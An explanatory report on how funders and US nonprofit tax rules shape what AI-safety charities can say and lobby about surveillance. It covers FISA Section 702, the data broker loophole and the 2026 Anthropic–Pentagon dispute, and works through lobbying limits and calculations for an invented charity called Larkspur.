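# How funders and nonprofit law limit what AI safety groups can say about surveillance

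## The groups, their funders and the surveillance laws at issue

The United States has a few dozen frontier-risk organizations, nonprofits that exist mainly to reduce the risk that the most capable AI systems cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over the systems themselves. Some do technical work. METR, in Berkeley, measures what new models can do, and Redwood Research studies how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. Others try to change policy. The Center for AI Safety organized the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the Future of Life Institute organized that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest of these groups, wants an international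 halt to the development of superintelligence. Encode, which began as a student movement, works largely on state bills, and Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington.

AI safety groups get their money from a few funders. The largest has long been Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly directs the giving of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Longview Philanthropy advises other wealthy donors. All three are catastrophic-risk funders, meaning they choose AI grants mainly by how they expect them to affect the risk of global catastrophe.

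None of these groups was founded to work on surveillance. Civil liberties organizations such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the American Civil Liberties Union have done that for decades, largely with other donors. In 2026, an AI company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, and in the same months Congress had to decide whether to renew a major surveillance law. These events gave frontier-risk organizations an obvious occasion to take a surveillance position, meaning a public stance on how governments now collect, buy, search or analyse people's data. What an organization could do depended partly on its funders and partly on its tax status.

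### Four legal forms

Most frontier-risk organizations are 501(c)(3) charities, named after the section of the tax code that exempts them from income tax. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. In return, a charity may not take part in a campaign for or against a candidate, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of its activities (Chung 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). A charity that breaks either rule can lose its exemption. Congress added the lobbying restriction in 1934 and the campaign ban in 1954, with very little recorded debate on either. Charities can legally do some lobbying, but people have long misunderstood this. Lyndon Johnson, who proposed the campaign ban in the Senate, mistakenly said the older rule denied exemption to every organization that lobbied.

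A private foundation is also a 501(c)(3) organization, but its money usually comes from one donor or family, as with Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The tax code treats a new 501(c)(3) group as a private foundation by default. To count as a public charity instead, the group has to ask for that status and generally show that it has public support. Foundations face stricter rules on lobbying. They cannot choose the numerical limits on lobbying spending that most charities can, and they owe tax on money they spend on lobbying or earmark for a grantee's lobbying. They may still give to charities that lobby.

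A 501(c)(4) organization, or social welfare group, may lobby without a set limit. It may also support or oppose candidates as long as that is not its primary activity, but its donors get no charitable deduction. Some groups therefore pair such an organization with a charity. Americans for Responsible Innovation is a 501(c)(4) organization that operates alongside a charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation. The Center for AI Safety is a charity with a lobbying affiliate, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

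A political action committee, or PAC, raises and spends money to elect or defeat candidates. A federal PAC registers with the Federal Election Commission and reports its larger donors by name. An ordinary PAC can give to campaigns, within legal caps. A super PAC can raise unlimited sums but must spend them independently of the candidates it favours. A 501(c)(4) organization may set up a PAC, but a 501(c)(3) charity may not. Lobbying for a surveillance bill doesn't require a PAC. PACs matter to a charity mostly because it may end up acting like one if it starts praising or attacking senators over their surveillance votes as an election approaches.

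### Section 702 and the data the government buys

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. Elsewhere in FISA, the government generally has to show a judge probable cause that a particular target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 removed that step for foreigners abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence first write a certification containing rules for choosing targets, handling what the agencies collect about Americans, and searching the results. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews those rules and can approve them for up to a year. The agencies then pick the individual targets themselves and direct American phone, email and cloud companies to help.

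The government estimates that it had 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), on the community news site anoni.net. No American may be a target, but when an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too and store it in the same database.

The warrant dispute concerns the next step, when the FBI and other agencies search the stored messages for particular Americans without needing a warrant. The FBI reports 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. In testimony published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, Goitein (2026) objected that the FBI does not track all of its searches, so the true number may be much higher. The drop in reported searches is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears.

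Both sides also cite the 2024 law that last renewed the program. In a fact sheet, Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, credits the law with more than 50 reforms to protect civil liberties and improve the FBI's compliance. Goitein complains that it greatly widened the range of American companies that the government can compel to assist.

Defenders of warrantless searches argue that the government already holds these messages lawfully and may read what it holds. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the search to an FBI agent getting a suspect's tax returns from the Internal Revenue Service. It also points out that the surveillance court has four times declined to treat an FBI search as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The tax comparison is weak because a taxpayer knowingly sends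 the return to the government. The legal point is more serious, but in *United States v. Hasbajrami* a federal district court held in early 2025 that searching for an American's messages requires a warrant unless an established exception applies. It was the first court to reach that conclusion, and the case was on appeal when the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* came out in March 2026.

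Congress could settle the matter by statute. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan 2026 bill, would require warrants for many searches of Americans' data, including data held under Section 702. Some members of Congress fear that warrants would slow urgent investigations. In response, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) cites the bill's exceptions for emergencies. The group also argues that when the government has good reason to suspect an American, it could likely show probable cause.

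Much of the disagreement over Section 702 depends on whether people are judging the whole program or only the practice of searching its database for Americans without a warrant. The government says that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, the morning intelligence summary, relies on information collected under Section 702. That figure supports the program as a whole, but it doesn't measure the value of the warrantless searches. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the main government watchdog, reported in 2023 that agencies had not shown those searches to be nearly as valuable as the program overall.

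Government agencies also buy personal information from data brokers, companies that collect and resell it, and a warrant rule limited to the Section 702 database would not cover those purchases. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Privacy advocates call this practice the data broker loophole and want Congress to close it together with the loophole for database searches.

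AI matters here because it reduces the labor needed to analyze purchased records. Most of these records reveal little on their own. Analysts could always piece them together into an account of somebody's life, but only for a few people at a time, and that limit protected everyone else. Amodei argues that a powerful model can assemble such accounts automatically and "at massive scale". His argument depends on current law allowing this, whether or not any agency does it today. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) likewise warns that access to commercial language models gives the Pentagon a surveillance tool it could use on Americans. In a companion article, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) extends the concern to foreign intelligence work, where she thinks the use of these models erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties.

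### The events of 2026

Anthropic makes the Claude models, which American defense and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a contract for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business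 with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for companies whose products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin treated nearly all of these events as undisputed.

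Anthropic feared that the Pentagon would use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, but Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had "no interest" in doing so and that such surveillance was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides were to some extent talking about different things. If an agency may lawfully buy location records on millions of people and analyze them with a model, then a contract for all lawful uses permits it, and Amodei would call the result mass surveillance whether or not Parnell would. A contract can prohibit this use for one company's models, but only legislation can prohibit it across the government, which is why the dispute led so directly to the surveillance bills in Congress.

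Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In San Francisco, Lin ruled provisionally for the company on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for it on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial management of military technology during a war. On September 25 the court upheld that designation 2–1. The majority found it reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

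On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) used three earlier cases to predict, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably grant it.

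Section 702 lapsed on June 12, during the litigation, for the first time since Congress passed it. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) reported that the House was due to take up an extension that month, but that an uproar over Bill Pulte, Trump's choice for acting Director of National Intelligence, threatened its passage.

Collection continued regardless because the surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification in March, and under the 2008 law existing orders stay in force until they expire. Companies that receive directives under that certification must still obey them, and the court can hold a company in contempt if it defies an order to comply. The March order is secret, so outsiders know of it from lawmakers and congressional aides. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. If Congress has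 not acted by then, the government will generally need a court order based on probable cause for each target.

After Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, supporters of Section 702 in both parties began looking for a way to restore it before the new Congress arrived in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described a plan by Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, to attach the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act before January because in the new year, he said, "it's going to be a very different 702" that Congress renews.

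The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress to support a renewal, warning that delay would put lives at risk. EFF and more than 25 other groups wrote on November 12 to oppose adding a renewal to the defense bill. They wanted a proper debate, a warrant or other court order for searches of Americans' messages, and an end to the data broker loophole. In *EFF to Congress*, Guariglia (2026) also objected to putting the renewal into a government funding bill.

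Negotiators from the two chambers were still working on the defense bill on November 18 and had not reached a decision on Section 702. On December 4, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still listed two questions as unsettled, whether the final text would include the renewal and whether the renewal would come with a warrant requirement. A group that wanted to influence the result might therefore have only weeks, or it might have until the middle of March if the renewal stayed out of the defense bill.

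### An invented charity

Larkspur is an imaginary frontier-risk organization facing this choice. It is a 501(c)(3) charity that depends on grants from catastrophic-risk funders and has no 501(c)(4) affiliate. Until now, it has lobbied only on frontier AI. Its staff meet legislators and their aides to argue for or against particular bills, which is direct lobbying.

In late 2026 its director proposes a project to campaign to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages. Most of the budget would pay for research and public education. A smaller part would pay for direct lobbying, in which staff would ask Senate offices to support the Government Surveillance Reform Act, and for grassroots lobbying, mainly advertisements urging the public to call their senators about the bill.

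| Larkspur's figures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Yearly spending on its exempt purposes | $3,000,000 |
| Direct lobbying on frontier AI, already under way | $220,000 |
| Proposed surveillance project, in total | $400,000 |
| Grassroots lobbying within the project | $90,000 |
| Direct lobbying within the project | $30,000 |
| Research and public education within the project | $280,000 |

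## Deciding whether an action counts as lobbying

Larkspur's director has labeled $120,000 of the $400,000 surveillance project as lobbying and the other $280,000 as research and public education. The labels matter because tax law caps what a charity spends on lobbying but not what it spends on research. The labels are guesses until someone checks each planned article, email and meeting against the legal definition of lobbying.

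A precise definition exists for charities that have made the 501(h) election, a choice to have their lobbying measured by spending limits instead of by the vague "substantial part" test. Suppose Larkspur has made it. Its lawyer would work from eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, the government's online text of the Treasury regulation, and would ask up to four questions about each communication:

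1. Does it refer to specific legislation?
2. Does it reflect a view on that legislation?
3. Does it go to legislators and other officials, or to the public?
4. If it goes to the public, does it encourage people to act?

A message to a senator's office is direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A message to the public that does both is grassroots lobbying only if it also encourages people to act on the legislation.

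### Working through the questions

Legislation means action by Congress, a state legislature, a local council or a similar body, or by voters on a ballot measure. Only introducing, amending, enacting, defeating or repealing a bill, resolution or similar item counts as action. Courts, executive agencies, school boards, housing authorities and zoning boards are not legislative bodies. Senate confirmations count, so a charity that asks people to write to senators about a cabinet nominee is lobbying. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent also counts, from the moment the President's representative starts negotiating it. A group seeking an international agreement on AI could therefore be lobbying long before there is a text to vote on.

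The legislation must be specific, but it can be a bill that nobody has introduced yet. A charity is lobbying if it urges readers to ask their state legislators for a bill like one in a neighboring state. A slogan isn't specific enough. In one of the regulation's examples, a pamphlet includes a coupon for readers to send to their legislators with the words "I support a drug-free America", which isn't lobbying because people do not associate the phrase with any particular bill. By the same reasoning, "stop mass surveillance" is a slogan, but "Congress should require a warrant before the FBI searches Section 702 data for Americans" is almost certainly a specific proposal, even if Larkspur never names a bill. "Close the data broker loophole" is harder to classify, and a cautious charity would treat it as specific.

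The second question, whether the communication reflects a view on the legislation, is usually easy to answer. Larkspur could send every senator an impartial summary of the Government Surveillance Reform Act without lobbying, but a summary that recommended a vote would reflect a view and count as lobbying.

On the third question, any employee of a legislature counts, even a junior aide. An executive official counts if they may help shape the legislation and the main purpose of the contact is to influence it. Asking a White House adviser to support the surveillance bill is therefore direct lobbying, but asking the same adviser how agencies use Section 702 is not.

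The fourth question, whether the charity encourages action, needs the most care. A charity encourages action if it tells people to contact a legislator, gives the legislator's phone number or address, or supplies a petition or postcard. It also does so if it merely says that a legislator who will vote on the bill is opposed or undecided, represents the reader, or sits on the committee considering it. Naming the main sponsor to identify the bill does not count.

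In several examples from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Charity Excise Taxes* (2020), a small change in wording determines whether an advertisement counts as lobbying. The advertisement opposes a farm bill but doesn't ask anyone to do anything. It is grassroots lobbying if it mentions that Senator Y, or "the junior Senator from State Z", favors the bill, but it isn't lobbying if it complains that most senators from the Farm Belt states favor the bill, because that doesn't single out any senator.

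### The exceptions, and an extra rule for advertisements

A charity can publish research that argues for a bill, and hand it to senators, without lobbying. The regulation counts research as nonpartisan even if it takes a position, as long as it gives "a sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to form their own opinion. The charity must not aim it only at people on one side or directly encourage readers to contact legislators.

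For example, a study might find a pesticide extremely harmful, call a pending Senate ban a much-needed remedy, and name undecided senators on the committee. It still qualifies as nonpartisan analysis rather than lobbying if it also covers the pesticide's advantages and doesn't ask readers to write to anyone. A fact sheet that leaves out the contrary evidence does not qualify.

To be a fair account, a Larkspur report supporting the surveillance bill would have to include the government's case for warrantless searches. A report that gave only the number of FBI searches and the court ruling against them would probably not qualify.

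Larkspur could also lose the exception by how it later used the report. If a charity later sends out such material with a direct request to contact legislators, the cost of preparing it can count as grassroots spending. Only costs the charity paid in the six months before it first sent the material with that request can count, and only if it prepared the material mainly for lobbying. The charity can avoid this by distributing the material widely without the request, either beforehand or at the same time. If the material is one-sided, that distribution must be at least as wide as the one with the request.

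In the regulation's example, an organization spends $5,000 on a report for a lobbying campaign, leaves copies at its office, then mails it to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact legislators. The whole cost counts as grassroots lobbying. If the organization had first sent the report to universities and newspapers and advertised it in its newsletter, only the cost of the letter and of copying and mailing the report to those 10,000 people would have counted.

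Larkspur has more money at stake. In the worst case, it would spend its entire $280,000 research and education budget on material about the bill, then release that material within six months and only with a request to call senators. Its grassroots lobbying spending would then rise from $90,000 to $370,000. Publishing the material properly before adding the request would prevent this.

Another exception covers technical advice that a legislature asks for. The charity regulation adopts the conditions by reference from a rule for private foundations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012). The legislature or a committee must make the request in writing, and every member of that body must be able to see the answer. If a Senate committee wrote to Larkspur asking how agencies might use language models to search Section 702 data, Larkspur could reply and include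 opinions directly related to the question. If one senator wrote with the same question, or an aide phoned, a reply that took a view on the bill would be direct lobbying unless it qualified as nonpartisan analysis.

The self-defense exception lets a charity talk to legislators about measures that might affect its own existence, powers, tax exemption or ability to receive deductible gifts. It does not cover a foundation that asks a state legislature to keep funding its research contract, because losing the contract would change only what the foundation does. Larkspur could use the exception to oppose a bill that stripped AI charities of their tax exemption, but not to oppose a surveillance bill, even if its staff expected the government to read their messages.

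A charity may discuss a broad social problem even while Congress is considering bills on it. Larkspur can explain to anyone, including senators, how AI makes surveillance cheaper, as long as it does not discuss the merits of a specific proposal or ask people to contact legislators.

The rules are stricter for paid advertisements that run in the two weeks before a legislature or a full committee votes on a highly publicized bill. The IRS presumes that such an advertisement is grassroots lobbying if it takes a view on the bill's general subject and either refers to the bill or urges the public to contact legislators about the subject. An advertisement that refers to the bill can therefore count as lobbying even if it doesn't encourage anyone to act. A charity can rebut the presumption by showing that it regularly runs similar advertisements whatever Congress is doing, or that the timing had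 nothing to do with the vote. The rule, which dates from 1990, covers television, radio, billboards, and general-circulation newspapers and magazines, but does not mention the internet.

Larkspur's planned advertisements urge people to call their senators about the bill, so they are grassroots lobbying whenever they appear. Suppose that, to avoid this, the director instead ran a newspaper advertisement that said only "No Section 702 renewal without warrants". That would not be lobbying if it appeared three weeks before a vote, but it might be if it appeared three days before. If Congress dropped the renewal without voting, the special rule would not apply. In early December 2026, the director could not know whether or when Congress would vote.

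It is also unclear whether the renewal would count as highly publicized. The regulation requires frequent coverage on television and radio and in newspapers, and a significant part of the public must know about the legislation. In its example of a qualifying bill, several nightly network news programs covered the bill, most of the ten largest newspapers ran more than one front-page article about it, and four of them ran editorials. A dispute about database searches may not get that much coverage.

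### Larkspur's options

| Action | Usual answer | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Report on AI and Section 702 | Not lobbying | One-sided support for a bill if sent to legislators; later use with a request to contact them |
| Article endorsing the Government Surveillance Reform Act by name | Not lobbying | A request to act, a phone number, or the names of undecided senators |
| The same article sent to a senator's office | Direct lobbying | Enough balance to qualify as nonpartisan analysis |
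| Email asking supporters to call Congress about the bill | Grassroots lobbying | Direct lobbying if the supporters are members |
| Comment to an agency on its rules | Not lobbying | A request that the agency support a bill |
| Friend-of-the-court brief | Not lobbying | Nothing in the brief itself |
| Criticism of a Pentagon contract | Not lobbying | Asking legislators for a law against it, or urging the public to ask |
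| Testimony on a city camera ordinance | Direct lobbying | A written request from the council or its committee |
| Signing a coalition letter to Congress | Direct lobbying | A letter that takes no view on specific legislation |

Publicly urging that a bill be passed doesn't always count as lobbying. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity's newsletter article praises a pending bill and recommends that the legislature enact it. This is not lobbying because the article doesn't encourage readers to do anything. Larkspur could publish an equally one-sided endorsement on its website, but a web editor could turn it into grassroots lobbying by adding a "contact your senator" form at the bottom.

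Emailing the article to a senator's office is different because the recipient is a legislator, and direct lobbying needs no call to action. However, if the senator receives the article as a subscriber to Larkspur's newsletter, Larkspur has not lobbied. If an aide then writes back asking for more information, a reply that supports the bill is direct lobbying. The rule on later use applies only to grassroots lobbying, so forwarding an article that Larkspur wrote for the public should not turn the original writing costs into lobbying costs. The staff time spent sending it and following up does count.

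How the email to supporters is classified depends on whether they are members. A member is someone who has given more than a nominal amount of money or time, so joining a free mailing list is not enough. An email that goes only to members and asks them to call Congress is direct lobbying if the bill is of direct interest to the charity and its members. If the email also goes to nonmembers, Larkspur can divide the cost between direct and grassroots lobbying only if members make up more than half of the recipients. Otherwise, the whole cost counts as grassroots lobbying. An email that asks members to get their friends to call is also grassroots lobbying. The difference matters because the cap on grassroots lobbying is much lower.

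Larkspur must count more of the email as lobbying than the sentence that asks people to call. In a message to the general public, everything on the same specific subject counts, including the background. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, all three pages of a mailing are grassroots lobbying, although two describe the shortage of child care and only the third asks for support for a child care bill. For messages to members, a charity may divide the cost reasonably between lobbying and education. In another example, an organization counts just one percent of a message's cost as lobbying because only two of its 200 lines ask readers to contact legislators, which is unreasonable under the regulation.

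The agency comment and the court brief are not lobbying because no legislature makes the decision. The Attorney General helps write the rules for searching the Section 702 database, so Larkspur could send the Justice Department a detailed proposal for stricter ones. It could also file a brief in the *Hasbajrami* appeal arguing that the Constitution requires a warrant. A win there might change surveillance practice more than any bill Larkspur could support, and neither the proposal nor the brief would count toward its lobbying cap.

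Criticism of a Pentagon contract is safe for the same reason, and Larkspur can involve Congress up to a point. In the regulation's example, a charity president who asks a member of Congress to write to an agency about its proposed regulations isn't engaging in direct lobbying. Larkspur could probably ask a senator to write to the Pentagon about the terms on which it buys AI models. Asking the same senator to amend the defense bill to prohibit those terms would be direct lobbying.

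City councils make legislation, so Larkspur would be lobbying if it volunteered to testify on an ordinance about street cameras. Newspaper reports of the testimony would not make it grassroots lobbying. If a school board were deciding whether to put the same cameras in its schools, the same testimony would not be lobbying, because the regulation treats school boards as administrative bodies. If the city put the cameras to a public vote, the voters would count as legislators, so an advertisement telling them how to vote would be direct lobbying.

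Signing a letter like the one that EFF and other groups sent to Congress in November is direct lobbying, even if another organization wrote it. Signing costs very little, mostly the staff time that Larkspur spends reading the letter and deciding whether to sign.

### The subject makes almost no difference

The regulation applies the same tests to all its examples, which involve pesticides, day care, drug control, nuclear submarines and the B-1 bomber. The subject matters only in marginal cases, such as when a charity claims the self-defense exception or writes to its members about a bill that directly interests them. A meeting with Senate staff about the Government Surveillance Reform Act is direct lobbying, just as Larkspur's existing meetings about frontier AI bills are.

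A charity's tax status does not prevent it from taking a position on surveillance. Even a charity with little room left under its lobbying cap can publish research, endorse a bill on its website, file briefs and criticize contracts.

A charity that misunderstands what counts as lobbying can become far too cautious. If Larkspur's board treated all policy work as lobbying, it would count the whole $400,000 project against the cap instead of $120,000, and would probably cancel the project. A charity can also undercount its lobbying by calling something education because it contains facts, or by assuming that a proposal without a bill number cannot be legislation.

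Some of the confusion comes from a second federal definition. According to Political Law Briefing's *Lobbying*, an article from the law firm Venable, the Lobbying Disclosure Act defines lobbying very differently from the tax code. Under the act, a charity may have to register and report to Congress if an employee spends more than 20 percent of their time on lobbying. The act's definition covers contacts with senior executive officials about regulations, programs and contracts as well as legislation. If Larkspur met a senior Pentagon official about the terms of an AI contract, the meeting would not be lobbying under the tax rules but could be under the disclosure act. Volunteering testimony to a congressional committee is direct lobbying for tax purposes, but the disclosure act exempts it. The act also does not require groups to report grassroots lobbying, which the tax rules cap tightly.

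Charities that have not made the 501(h) election cannot rely on the precise definition. Chung notes that their advocacy may be lobbying even if it mentions no specific legislation, and that one federal appeals court counted as lobbying articles that urged the public to react to general policy positions. Larkspur's website endorsement, which is safe with the election, could count as lobbying without it. The self-defense exception is also less certain for these charities. Alliance for Justice (2026), an association that advises nonprofits on advocacy, points out that the IRS has never issued binding guidance applying the exception to them, although two internal IRS memos from the 1970s suggest that it applies.

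### The ban on supporting or opposing candidates

The ban on campaigning makes no exception for small amounts. It covers federal, state and local offices, and it applies whether or not the charity has made the 501(h) election.

Larkspur could break the rule without writing "vote for" or "vote against", because the IRS looks at all the circumstances. As Chung explains, it considers whether a statement names a candidate, approves or disapproves of the candidate's actions, mentions voting, or appears shortly before an election. It also considers whether the issue has divided the candidates. A statement is safer if it belongs to a continuing series on the same subject, or if it is timed to something other than the election, such as a scheduled vote in Congress.

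Suppose a senator is running for reelection and a vote on Section 702 is a week away. If Larkspur runs an advertisement that names the senator, tying it to the vote helps show that Larkspur is not campaigning. But if the advertisement takes a side on the bill, it counts as grassroots lobbying because it names a senator who will vote on it. Larkspur should accept the lobbying label, since it can spend money on lobbying up to its cap but can't spend any on campaigning.

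A scorecard of surveillance votes is riskier. The IRS has approved one such publication, a charity's newsletter that listed how members of Congress had voted on issues important to the charity, along with the charity's own positions. The charity did not target places with elections. The IRS allowed the newsletter because the charity published the list after each Congress ended, without timing it to an election, and sent it to its usual small readership.

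A surveillance scorecard would cover only an issue that Larkspur cares about and compare politicians' positions with Larkspur's own, both of which the IRS regards as signs of bias in a voter guide. Larkspur could reasonably publish every member's votes in January 2027, after the current Congress ends, and send the list to its regular readers. If it added letter grades and mailed the list in October 2028 to voters in states with close Senate races, it would very likely break the ban on intervening in political campaigns. A scorecard can also be grassroots lobbying if it supports a pending bill and names the legislators who oppose it.

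Larkspur's staff keep their own political rights. The director may personally support a candidate, but not in Larkspur's publications or at its events, and Larkspur may not pay for the endorsement. Links on its website also need checking. If Larkspur linked to another group's scorecard and that page included endorsements of candidates, the IRS could treat the link as campaigning, depending on its context and how directly it led to the endorsements.

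Two churches and two religious nonprofits sued the IRS over the ban, and the Trump administration joined them in asking for a court order that would have stopped the agency from enforcing it against the two churches. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case on March 31, 2026, for lack of jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement*. In September the Justice Department told an appeals court that it largely agreed with the religious groups, as Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026) reported. The dispute is over what churches can do in politics, and the ban still applies in full to Larkspur, which is not a church.

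## Calculating how much lobbying a charity may do

Larkspur spends $220,000 a year on lobbying, and its surveillance project would add $120,000. Whether the total of $340,000 is too much depends on which test the IRS applies. The default is the "substantial part" test, which has no fixed limit, but a charity that makes the 501(h) election gets dollar limits instead.

### The "substantial part" test

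Neither Congress nor the IRS has said how much lobbying is substantial. Senator David Reed, apparently the rule's sponsor in 1934, wanted to stop people deducting gifts to groups that lobbied for the donors' own interests. He complained that the wording went much further and admitted that his committee had given its drafters "an impossible task", as Kindell and Reilly recount in *Lobbying Issues*, an IRS training text from the 1990s.

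Judges have not agreed on a method either. In *Seasongood* (1955), a federal appeals court held that lobbying was not substantial at about 5 percent of an organization's activities, though it is unclear how the court arrived at that figure. In a 1960 case about the League of Women Voters, the Court of Claims counted the time the League spent discussing issues and agreeing on positions before it lobbied anyone. In *Christian Echoes* (1972), another appeals court refused to rely on a percentage and weighed the lobbying against the organization's objectives and circumstances. Two years later, in *Haswell*, the Court of Claims treated lobbying at 16.6 to 20.5 percent of spending as strong but not conclusive evidence that the organization had lobbied too much. In *Nonprofit Legislative Speech*, Manny (2012) called the result a "smell test" and found that no court had considered such a claim since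 *Haswell*.

People have taken a rule of thumb from these cases that 5 percent is safe and anything above the *Haswell* range is not. Charities have little guidance for amounts in between. An internal IRS memo from 1975 called 10 percent "unjustifiably high" even as a trigger for a closer audit. The IRS considers time as well as money, including the time of unpaid volunteers. According to Political Law Briefing, the IRS still had not set a threshold as of 2026.

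Under this test, Larkspur would be in the unclear range. It now spends 7.3 percent of its budget on lobbying, and the project would raise that to 11.3 percent. If a court followed *League of Women Voters* and also counted all the research behind the campaign, the figure would be 20.7 percent, just above the *Haswell* range.

A charity can lose its exemption for a single year of excessive lobbying. It then owes a tax of 5 percent of that year's lobbying spending, and managers who approved the spending knowing it would likely end the exemption can owe another 5 percent. The IRS rarely imposes these penalties. Manny argues that the vague rule and severe penalty mostly deter charities that want to obey the law, because a charity that doesn't care can exploit the vagueness.

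### The 501(h) limits

Congress created the election in 1976, partly because people thought the vague standard encouraged selective enforcement. A charity elects by filing the one-page Form 5768. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, it can file at any time during the tax year, and the election applies to that year and every later one until the charity revokes it. Churches and private foundations cannot make the election.

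The limit depends on exempt-purpose spending, which is roughly everything a charity spends on its mission. Justia's *Tax on excess expenditures to influence legislation* (2019), a copy of the statute, includes administration and the lobbying itself in this total but leaves out separate fundraising units and payments to outside fundraisers. The percentage falls as spending rises:

| Exempt-purpose spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Larkspur's allowance |
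|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Everything above $1,500,000 | 5% | $75,000 |
| Total for $3,000,000 | | $300,000 |

No charity's limit can exceed $1 million. A charity may spend up to a quarter of its limit on grassroots lobbying. Larkspur could therefore spend its whole $300,000 on meetings with Senate staff, but no more than $75,000 of it on advertisements asking people to call their senators.

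With the surveillance project, Larkspur would exceed both limits:

| | Spending | Limit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lobbying | $340,000 | $300,000 | $40,000 |
| Grassroots lobbying | $90,000 | $75,000 | $15,000 |

A charity that exceeds a lobbying limit owes a 25 percent tax on the excess. If it exceeds both limits, the tax applies only to the larger excess, according to the Treasury regulation reproduced by FindLaw. Larkspur would therefore owe 25 percent of $40,000, or $10,000.

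This calculation assumes that Larkspur pays for the project out of its existing $3 million budget. If new grants paid for the whole project, total spending would be $3.4 million and the limits would rise to $320,000 and $80,000. Larkspur would still exceed both, but the tax would fall to $5,000.

Larkspur's accountant also has to count more than advertising bills and lobbyists' salaries. According to Political Law Briefing, lobbying costs include researching and preparing lobbying materials and a share of rent and other overhead. A charity that plans to spend up to its limit but leaves out overhead will exceed it.

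### Losing the exemption

Larkspur's director might decide that $10,000 is an acceptable price for a $400,000 project. An electing charity loses its exemption if its lobbying over four years adds up to more than 150 percent of its combined limits for those years, so exceeding a limit in one year doesn't by itself end the exemption. The same test applies separately to grassroots lobbying.

If Larkspur's budget stays at $3 million, its limits over four years total $1.2 million for all lobbying and $300,000 for grassroots lobbying. It would lose its exemption if it spent more than $1.8 million on all lobbying or more than $450,000 on grassroots lobbying. Four years at the planned level would total $1.36 million and $360,000, which are below those thresholds, so Larkspur could repeat the campaign every year, pay $10,000 in tax each time and keep its exemption.

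The grassroots limit is easier to break than the overall limit. In one of the regulation's examples, reproduced by FindLaw, a charity stays under its overall limit in all four years but spends $220,000 on grassroots lobbying, when the most it could spend without losing its exemption was $217,500. It loses its exemption, although it owed less than $20,000 in tax for the whole period.

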